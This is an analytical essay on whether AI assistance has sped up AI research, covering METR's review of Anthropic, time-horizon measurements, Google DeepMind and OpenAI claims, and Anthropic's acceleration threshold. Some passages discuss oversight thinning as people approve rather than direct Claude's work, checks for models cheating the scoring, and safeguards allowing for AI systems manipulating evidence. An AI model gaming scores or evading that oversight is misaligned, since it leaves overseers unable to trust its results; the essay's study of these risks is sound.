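The agents worked for 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. Two people working ordinary weeks put in about 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as long. That probably explains part of the difference, though being able to buy hundreds of extra hours at that price is also an advantage of using agents.

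More seriously, the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products. When agents try many ideas against one score, some of the top-scoring ideas will work only because they suit that test. A finding on small models helps with the next Claude only if it holds up in a large training run, and this one might not have.

Anthropic says the agents designed every experiment and that people's only meaningful role was to set the direction. But setting the direction included choosing the problem and writing the scoring rubric. Few open problems have such a clear floor and ceiling, and finding one that does is a substantial part of the research.

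Anthropic has also tested one small part of setting research direction, which is choosing what to do next. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It favored Opus 4.5 over the researcher in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview in 64%. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so the improvement is probably real but could be small.

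These figures don't mean Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. The company deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement, and it says so. The judge also knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, but nobody had tried Claude's suggestion, so flaws that only show up in practice stayed hidden. The test is more useful for comparing one Claude model with the next than for comparing Claude with researchers.

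### The decisions people keep

In engineering, people at Anthropic now set the goal and can leave the method to Claude. Anthropic still sees large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals, in both engineering and research. It thinks people are better at choosing worthwhile problems, telling sound results from doubtful ones and knowing when to abandon an approach.

People therefore still set the research direction. Who designs individual experiments varies. Claude designed all of them in the safety project, but in everyday research, according to one employee, people still come up with the ideas that the models test. Anthropic describes agents that build and train models themselves as a future development, so people presumably still decide when to start a large training run. The company has good reason to leave that decision to senior staff, because a large run ties up scarce chips.

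Anthropic itself raises the objection that people still do the most important part of the research and Claude is only a capable assistant. It replies that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's leading models, arrive years apart. In between, it says, most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and Claude is good at that kind of work.

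The reply is only partly convincing, because small steps also need chips. If Claude can code thirty experiments a week and the team has chips for ten, someone has to choose which ten to run, and that choice matters more now than it did when coding was the slow part.

Anthropic has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on Claude developing good judgment. If setting direction is 5% of the work and Claude can do the rest, a researcher who only sets direction could steer up to twenty times as much research, given enough chips to run it.

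### Bottlenecks to further acceleration

In that example, people's time becomes the limit. The researcher can steer at most twenty times as much work, however fast Claude does its 95%. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks behind this finding.

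A bottleneck is an input that cannot keep up with the others, such as chips or people's attention. Diminishing returns mean that each improvement takes more work to find than the last. METR's conclusion allows for milder forms of both. METR concludes that nothing in view seems likely to stop further acceleration, which is a weaker claim than predicting that progress will accelerate.

Bottlenecks are also hard to predict, because many appear only after something else has sped up, as happened with code review at Anthropic. Anthropic names several constraints that could come next, including chip production and the growth of the electricity grid. It also accepts that more compute and data might not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one. It still thinks a stall is unlikely, because every capability it can measure has kept improving. But research judgment is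 one of the hardest capabilities to measure, so this trend is weaker evidence for a forecaster than it seems.

### Present risk

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July was low, even though it thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because a useful warning comes well before the danger is high. But the low rating applies only to the July models, and at twice the old pace, the 16 weeks between then and METR's publication brought as much progress as 32 weeks used to.

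METR had reached a similar conclusion about older models in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Claude model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It did not think Anthropic's report had shown this, and relied instead on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

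It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully, and that this could add to the danger. In November, METR found much the same situation, with models improving about twice as fast while people still direct the work. Evidence that Claude cannot do the most important research alone is therefore no longer enough to show that the risk is low. Anthropic would also have to show that people can keep testing and securing its models at the faster pace.

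### Approving work and directing it

People often describe arrangements like Anthropic's as having "humans in the loop", a phrase that covers very different amounts of control. It can refer to a researcher who picks a problem, designs an experiment and asks Claude to code it, or to one who reads a short summary of a finished project and approves the next.

Directing research means choosing among everything the team could do, which takes an independent view of what matters. Someone who approves a proposal only accepts or rejects it, often based on Claude's own description, and never sees the options Claude left out. In the team with thirty possible experiments and chips for ten, a person who ranks all thirty controls that week's research, but if Claude ranks them and a person signs off on the top ten, Claude has made most of the choice, even though the records would show human approval in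 both cases.

A veto can still stop a reckless or wasteful project, and it keeps a person responsible for the outcome. It protects less against gradual drift in what the company studies, because each proposal can look sensible by itself.

It also weakens as the volume of work grows. Anthropic describes a possible future in which people still set directions and judge results, but a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Each person would answer for as much work as 100 to 1,000 people do now. In a 40-hour week, they would have 2.4 to 24 minutes to check what one worker would have produced in a week. Anthropic is far from that point, but its staff already cannot read everything their agents write.

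Automated review leaves people with less to check, but a reviewer from the same family of models may miss the same errors as the model that did the work. The person at the end of the process then relies on Claude's judgment of the result as well as on the result itself.

Anthropic can gain speed whenever a researcher moves from directing work to approving it, because approving takes less time. A rule that required only human approval would not prevent this shift. Counting how often people overrule Claude would not reliably reveal it, because that rate also falls when Claude improves. A better check would be to have researchers sometimes choose their ten experiments before seeing Claude's ranking, then compare the two lists.

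## Controlled tests of public models on AI research skills

METR also gives AI models its own tasks and scores the results. Kinniment and colleagues' update of 20 November 2026 covers models that anyone can pay to use, so other researchers can test the same models and dispute the findings, though they can't repeat the tests exactly. METR keeps most of its tasks private to stop developers from training on them. But it has published data and analysis code for its older tasks, and outside statisticians have used them to look for mistakes.

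### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses an AI model's ability in human working time. METR measures it using tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. TH1.1, the task set METR adopted in January 2026, has 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours.

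METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.

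Each model attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR checks for attempts in which the model cheated the scoring, then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)).

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that the capability index uses, t is the length of the task, β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%.

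For a model with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, the curve predicts success on 82% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% reliability is only about 1 hour 10 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly these horizons in early 2026.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The people METR times are new to each project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new employee than for someone who knows the code well.

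A model's chance of success can be far from even on individual tasks near its horizon. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company can therefore learn little from the horizon about whether the model will manage a particular job.

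### Longer tasks and a doubling every 3.6 months

By spring 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for TH1.1 to measure well, since it has no task longer than 30 hours. Since May, METR has warned that TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures, so if a model passes nearly every task, a horizon of 30 hours may fit its results about as well as one of 60.

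In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results and concluded that it would need more hard tasks to do so.

The new task set, TH2, adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. The length of task that the leading models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

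At that rate, the horizon would double 12 / 3.6 = 3.3 times in a year, growing by a factor of 2^3.3, or about 10. If the trend lasted another year, a 40-hour horizon would become a 400-hour one, or ten working weeks.

The estimated horizon of "a working week" is very uncertain. On the older tasks, METR's confidence intervals often ran from half the estimate to twice it. The same margin would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere from 20 to 80 hours, a difference of about seven months of progress at the current rate. The margin could be even wider on the new tasks, because METR estimated how long most of them take without timing anyone doing them.

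### Has the pace changed?

The update shows the leading public models still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, a pace they had already reached by January 2026. METR's first estimate, in 2025, was a doubling every seven months, or about threefold growth a year. After the release of TH1.1 that January, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the rate at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024.

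GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is hard to reconcile with a doubling of pace across the industry in October 2025. If GPT-5 had a horizon of 3 hours in August 2025, tenfold growth a year would lead to about 44 hours by October 2026, which is close to Astra's figure. Had the pace doubled in October 2025, horizons would have grown a hundredfold over the following year, to about 440 hours. A speedup of 1.4, METR's ratio for all developers together, would have led to about 110 hours, and measurement errors could be large enough to hide the difference between 44 and 110 hours.

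Both models are OpenAI's, so the comparison doesn't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic. It gives some support to nostalgebraist's view that Anthropic was repeating an earlier speedup at OpenAI, since OpenAI's pace does not seem to have doubled again.

AI progress can speed up even when the doubling time of time horizons stays steady. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes turned out to be barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

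Between GPT-4, which had a time horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-5, the leading models passed through the range where longer horizons were easier to achieve. METR's chart probably exaggerates their progress during that time, which would make any later speedup look smaller than it was. The horizons alone are poor evidence that the pace of progress stayed the same, but they make a full doubling of that pace at OpenAI look unlikely.

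### How much a horizon depends on the analysis

In March, METR (2026) published a set of checks on its own method, using TH1.1. Most of the reasonable alternatives gave recent models shorter horizons at 50% reliability:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use another reasonable curve | Up to 35% shorter for recent models |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 40% shorter for Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for other models |
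| Treat every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task | 10% to 15% shorter for recent models |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% shorter for the leading models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

The second row shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's time horizon. Removing the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of AI research problems among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the high scores are genuine because Opus 4.6 is generally good at this type of problem.

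In another check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell to 9 hours, even though its record had improved. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve slope gently, which also raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks. Removing those failures allowed the curve to drop more steeply, which shortened the horizon.

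METR judged that reasonable changes of method mostly kept its estimates within the published margins of error, and that the choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of curve. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in the move to TH1.1, the new horizons generally fell within the old margins, which is some evidence that the estimates are stable.

### The cost of timing people

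Errors in task lengths are a bigger concern for TH2 because most of its lengths are estimates. On the older tasks, METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of individual people's times were within a factor of three. A task estimated at eight hours could easily take two. Tasks whose lengths METR overestimated are also more likely to be among the longest in the set, so the best models' horizons tend to be too long.

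Timing more people would help, but it gets expensive as tasks get longer. Timing three people on each of 200 week-long tasks would take 24,000 hours of skilled work, or about twelve years of one person's time. Some attempts would fail, and METR's method uses only the times from successful ones. By the time the work was finished, those tasks might also be too easy for the models.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such errors matter. Accounting for people's failed attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, because a task that many people fail is harder than it appears from the times of successful attempts alone. If human times were consistently off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

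The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR overstated every task's length by 50%, every model's horizon would be 50% too long, but the rate of growth would be the same. The rate changes only if the errors differ between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look too short, and progress since models began to solve them would look too slow.

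METR's update also uses a capability index, MCI, which it fits with a separate statistical model. An index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index can help because it need not depend on how long tasks take humans. But a five-point gain means little to people outside the field, who can more easily picture a week of work.

### Designing tests for METR's own staff

METR has also begun to test research judgment, using people to score the results because a computer cannot.

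In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff rated the designs. Newsroom America reports that staff considered none of them useful. Faisal, in a fuller account, writes that none was good enough for METR to use, but that Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar".

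These accounts are compatible if the best designs had some merit but needed too much work to be worth using. In that case, "not useful" fairly describes the practical result but leaves out the improvement over the year. The size of that improvement is hard to judge because the two ratings are in words, not numbers.

The task is a good choice in one respect, since METR's researchers design evaluations for a living and know what they need. But their needs are unusual, so a design they rejected might have suited another group. Researchers also discard plenty of their colleagues' ideas, so it would be useful to compare this with how often METR's staff would adopt a design from a human researcher given the same brief and the same amount of time.

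### Scoring philosophical arguments

In another of METR's tests, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset it had already used in September to test Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). LMCA, described in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026), is meant to measure reasoning on questions that nobody can settle by calculation or experiment, such as whether people have free will. Experts may never agree on the answer to such a question, but they can often agree that a particular objection is weak.

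The dataset has 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects including ethics, politics and AI safety. Human raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including whether its claims are correct, how central its target is to the position and how much damage it does. They also give it an overall score. The model scores the same critiques.

One example concerns the philosophical question of whether facts alone can show what someone ought to do. The argument's first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". The human raters scored this critique at or near 0 overall, because the first premise only reports what someone believes. The moral claim enters with the second premise,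 which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, rated the bad critique 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reached the wrong conclusion without thinking much. Detailed examples in the instructions led models to reason more carefully and avoid some of these mistakes.

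One way to score a model is to compare its ranking of the critiques with a person's. For each pair the model puts in the wrong order, its error grows by the difference between the person's two scores. The total is divided by the number of pairs, including those in the right order. Suppose a person gives three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model swaps the first two. One of the three pairs is wrong, so the model's error is 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13. If the model reversed the whole order, its error would be about 0.53.

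A low score therefore means that a model disagreed with particular people. One author, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so a model that disagreed with her for good reasons would lose marks. Experts discussed their largest disagreements and could revise their ratings, which should have removed some obvious oversights.

The choice of critiques could also raise or lower scores. Cooper and colleagues deliberately added some on which the best AI judges disagreed, which makes the test harder for models. But the long critiques they wrote are nearly always strong, so a model could score well by recognising their style. In their experiments on models available in 2025, more capable models generally scored better, but letting a model reason at length before answering didn't usually help.

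### Open-ended research

METR has also tried tasks closer to a research project. In one, called Sunlight, a model carries out open-ended research and writes a report. METR (2026) used it to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release in September.

On an open-ended research task in June, METR saw the earlier Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. The model also occasionally misread subtle instructions in hard software tasks. A model with these faults can waste a correctly run experiment by measuring the wrong thing.

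Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, told MIT Technology Review that tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". People have to score the results, and METR has too few of these tasks to calculate a rate of improvement like the one for time horizons.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. Newsroom America reports that he was not surprised that the models were weak on open-ended tasks, and that he thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

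### Comparison with the Anthropic assessment

METR's assessment of Anthropic relied on the company's records, but METR had separately tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR (2026) identifies this version as "Model 3 Early" in the assessment. METR found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

METR based that judgment mainly on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It also used Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its researchers. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The judgment is therefore only partly independent of Anthropic, but it shows that at least one of the newest models on the assessment's chart did well on a task that METR ran itself.

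METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. This agrees with the assessment's finding that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. One possible reason, based on the judgment tests, is that a model that can finish a week of well-specified work may still choose the wrong work to do.

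Those tests also limit how far the doubled pace applies. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found since 2024 is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and METR's figure for Anthropic has the same limit. Judgment may be improving faster than it used to, but there are too few earlier scores to tell.

A model with poor judgment can still speed up research, because a person can supply the judgment. METR tested this combination in a pilot that compared people using Fable 5 with people using Opus 4.6, but the task had a clear goal, and METR published the pilot as an unpolished note with less review than its main research. Repeating it with a task in which people had to choose the goal would show whether better models also help with the decisions that METR's judgment tests are meant to measure.

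## Evidence from other AI developers

If AI assistance doubled the pace at Anthropic, other companies whose researchers use similar tools should have sped up too. Google DeepMind looked for a speedup in its own research in October 2026 and found no significant one. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that its researchers were coding faster and running more experiments, but it thought overall progress had probably sped up by less.

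### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the first model in the Gemini 4 family. In a part on the risks of automated research, Google reports no significant "end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, where "end-to-end" presumably means from an idea to a finished model. Google also reports that AI was automating some components of the work, but people remained involved.

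Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of the pace of research. According to The Decoder, AI generated 25% of new code at Google in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026. The total amount of new code would have tripled over that period if people had kept writing as much by hand, but it would not have changed if they had written two-thirds less. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, a similar share to Google's, yet the two companies' capability indices moved quite differently.

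The 88% figure measures how often people are involved, not how much of their time AI saves. If the other 12% of changes took no human time and the 88% took as long as before, engineers could make about 14% more changes. If AI also halved the time people spent on the 88%, they could make 2.3 times as many.

Argon scored above the trend on Google's index. Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment, which fits what Fortune (2026) had reported two months earlier, in August. The magazine described stalled models and missed deadlines at DeepMind, and an anonymous engineer told it that Google usually responds to underperformance with "a huge reorg" and a reallocation of compute.

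One high score is not enough to tell whether the pace has changed. Anthropic was in a similar position after Mythos Preview in April 2026, and a lasting change looked likely only after another six months of models. Google may have been right in October that there had been no lasting change, but its next few models will be a better test.

Outsiders also cannot verify the steady index. Google's report has sections on independent external testing for biological, chemical and cyber risks, but its assessment of AI research has no such section. METR's study of Anthropic was heavily redacted, but an outside team had seen the underlying data.

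### Kavukcuoglu's remark

On 29 November the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faridi (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* that he also credited it with improving the lab's standing against its competitors.

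Kavukcuoglu seems to have meant something looser than AI that builds its successors, although his statement sounds like a reversal of the October finding. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, describes AI systems that help researchers design networks, tune settings, generate training data and debug the next model. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own. This description is close to Google's own finding that AI automates some components while people stay involved.

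AI can also be a major cause of progress even when the pace of progress stays the same. Suppose Google's index rises by 15 points in each of two years. In the second year, AI assistance supplies 5 of the points, and gains from other sources fall from 15 points to 10 because the easy discoveries have run out. Google could then truthfully report a steady pace even as Kavukcuoglu truthfully called AI a major factor. Progress in the second year would be 1.5 times as fast as it would have been without AI (15 points instead of 10).

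Kavukcuoglu also linked self-improvement to faster releases. Google released four Gemini 4 models, named Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal notes that each balances speed and depth differently, so they look more like versions of one generation than four successive advances. The releases may also have come close together because earlier models were late, given Fortune's account of missed deadlines.

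Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the compute that Google uses to develop its next models. This could matter more than AI's share of the code, because whoever controls the chips decides which experiments run. How much it matters depends on which decisions the agents make, since an agent that adjusts settings within a researcher's experiment has far less influence than one that divides chips between projects.

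The October finding is the stronger evidence about pace because it is based on a measured trend. Both statements also suited Google. A finding of acceleration in a safety report would raise questions about whether the company's safeguards could keep up, while talk of self-improvement in a financial newspaper makes a lab look competitive. Google had reason to want to look competitive, because the forecasting company FutureSearch considered it far behind the leading developers and Argon entered the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking in ninth place.

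### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes how its researchers' work had changed over the year. They use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and their use is growing faster than other teams' at the company. They contribute code faster and run more experiments. The agents take on more complex tasks than before and succeed at them more often.

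OpenAI also announced that it had met a goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI defines this as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. The trade press reported the milestone, including in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026), but the judgment that OpenAI had reached it was based on the company's own measurements.

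METR's tests of public models give the claim some outside support. In November, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If its time horizon is 40 hours and its success rate falls with task length as gradually as Claude Opus 4.6's, it would succeed at about 58% of tasks that take a person three working days. An intern with that success rate would be useful, but someone would have to check all their work.

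The next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eighteen months after the intern. Meeting it would not require progress to speed up. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR measured for public models, a horizon of three working days would grow to 96 working days in eighteen months. But a researcher also has to choose worthwhile problems, and a longer time horizon does not guarantee that ability.

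OpenAI is more cautious about overall progress. It says AI research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't speed up as much as coding and experiments have. But it thinks agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research, partly because many of its staff have that impression. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

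Counts of code and experiments measure what goes into research. To see whether the resulting models are improving faster, OpenAI would need a capability index that covers several years. It has an index of the right kind, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that it uses for its own models. The index appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) discusses it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In the system card, OpenAI also assesses AI self-improvement as a risk category alongside biological, chemical and cyber capabilities.

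### How the three companies' evidence compares

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Capability index covering released and unreleased models | Internal capability index, plus human involvement in code changes | Researchers' use of agents, code and experiments |
| Period | October 2025 to October 2026 | Up to Argon, in October 2026 | Mainly 2026, up to September |
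| Baseline | March 2024 to October 2025 | The index's own earlier trend | How researchers worked before |
| Result | About twice the earlier pace | No significant acceleration | Faster work, with a smaller effect expected on overall progress |
| Who checked it | METR, using Anthropic's records | Google | OpenAI |

OpenAI's account is the easiest to reconcile with the others, and Mowshowitz is right that METR's result is consistent with it. But the increases in code and experiments that OpenAI describes would also be consistent with overall progress only 1.2 times as fast as before, so they add little support for a doubling.

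Anthropic's and Google's results are harder to reconcile, since both companies used a capability index and got different answers. Part of the difference may come from their baselines. Epoch AI found that the industry's best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. If two companies' models improved identically, one with a baseline that began in 2022 could therefore report a near-doubling, while one with a baseline that began in mid-2024 could report a steady pace. Google's index may have been rising at a steady but already fast rate, while Anthropic's baseline may have been unusually slow.

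A modest speedup could also go undetected. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154.0 on the public index, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4. If Google's models normally gained 15 points a year on that scale, a speedup of 1.3 would add only about 2 points in six months, which is within the margin of error for that one model. Google's internal index may be more precise, but "no significant acceleration" could still be compatible with a speedup near the bottom of METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

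A full doubling that lasted a year would be much easier to detect, so some of the difference between the companies is probably real. Google's tools may explain this difference. Its engineers use its own Gemini models, and The Decoder reports that some DeepMind employees may also use Anthropic's Claude Code, probably because Google has no real alternative. Anthropic's staff get new Claude models before anyone outside the company.

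If a developer's AI tools lag slightly behind Anthropic's, their effect on its overall progress could be very hard to detect. Suppose Google's researchers gained as much from AI in 2026 as Anthropic's reported in August 2025. Greenblatt's formula implies that Google's methods would then improve about 1.25 times as fast. If better methods account for half of overall progress and training compute accounts for the rest, overall progress would speed up by only about an eighth.

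Google attributed Argon's high score to extra compute, whereas METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Both explanations can be true, because Google was explaining a single model's score and METR was explaining a year-long trend at a different company.

Google's finding is some evidence against the view that AI assistance explains most of Anthropic's speedup. AI writes most of the code at both companies, but only Anthropic appears to have doubled its pace. Either Anthropic gets much more out of AI than Google does, or something else contributed a good deal to its speedup. Google's weaker tools make the first explanation credible, but nobody has published measurements of researcher uplift that would allow a direct comparison of the two companies.

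### Why one company's rate is not the industry's

METR studied the models, staff and compute of one company, Anthropic, which had invited the study. The company most willing to open its records may be one where AI has made an unusually large difference. When METR added other developers' models to the benchmark analysis, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4.

Companies also make their big advances at different times. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls that the company saw its first convincing results from training reasoning models in mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow. OpenAI's capability trend turned upward in 2024, and its competitors later adopted the same kind of training. A study of OpenAI alone in 2024 might have reported a doubling that had not yet happened at other companies.

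Even an exact figure for Anthropic would not show how fast the industry is advancing, because that also depends on which developer is ahead. Suppose Anthropic and a competitor each used to gain 15 points a year, and Anthropic now gains 29 while the competitor still gains 15. If they start the year level, the industry's best score rises by 29 points, almost twice the old rate. If Anthropic starts 14 points behind, it only draws level by the end of the year, and the best score rises by 15 points, as before.

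## Anthropic's own risk reports and its acceleration threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets out what the company will do if AI doubles the pace of its progress. The current version took effect on 8 July. In August, Anthropic said publicly that it had not yet met this threshold, and by November it said that it had.

### How Anthropic defines the threshold

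Anthropic is concerned about AI that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as weapons development and AI itself. For now, it tests only whether AI could do this in AI research, which is easier to assess. Faster AI progress could also bring the other dangers sooner.

The company would act in either of two situations. In one, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is the acceleration threshold, which has three conditions:

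1. Anthropic observes or expects double the usual pace of improvement in its models' overall capabilities. The pace must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest extended pace it has seen without that help.
2. Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
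3. If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

"Extended" means over at least three generations of models, so one unusually good past release does not raise the threshold. METR used a different baseline, the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic averaged 15 points a year on its index over that period but 18 during its best three generations, the threshold would be 36 points a year, not 30. The recent pace of about 29 would then be well below that. Anthropic also does not define when AI's help became "significant", and that date determines how much of 2025 can count towards the baseline.

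The word "plausibly" makes the second condition easy to meet. METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the speedup meets it, and a guess of half would too.

The first condition is much harder to meet if the comparison is with a world without AI. By METR's figures, AI multiplies the pace by only about 1.7, so on this strict reading the condition fails, even though the pace has doubled compared with the past. On a looser reading, "the rate we'd expect" means the rate if the old trend had continued. The second condition gives some support to the looser reading, because it would have little left to check if the first had already removed the effects of hiring and extra compute. Anthropic has not published a worked example that would settle the question.

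The word "expects" lets the company act before the evidence is complete, which is sensible because benchmark scores describe research that has already happened. But Anthropic gives no time limit or required level of confidence, so on a literal reading, a company that expected a doubling five years from now would already have crossed the threshold.

Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision addressed the case of a company whose overall pace is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI. Anthropic decided that such a company would not meet the threshold, because the trend might well continue without accelerating. A developer could therefore depend on AI for most of its research and stay below the threshold, as long as discoveries were getting harder to find at a rate that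 offset AI's contribution.

### What the company must do after crossing it

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop developing or releasing models. It plans to take these steps:

- Fund ambitious research into protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers.
- Keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Anthropic calls this an "eyes on everything" state.
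- Test Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by examining what happens inside the network.
- Improve its own search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, until it finds more than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes together.
- Report on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert.

Anthropic also recommends much stricter standards for the whole industry. Under these standards, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither a state nor a malicious insider, even the chief executive, could use its models or stolen copies of them to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The developer should also show that its models have no dangerous goals, allowing for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic writes of these standards that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because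 if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

Anthropic does promise to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case and Anthropic's precautions are weaker. Both promises depend on knowing a great deal about competitors, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information.

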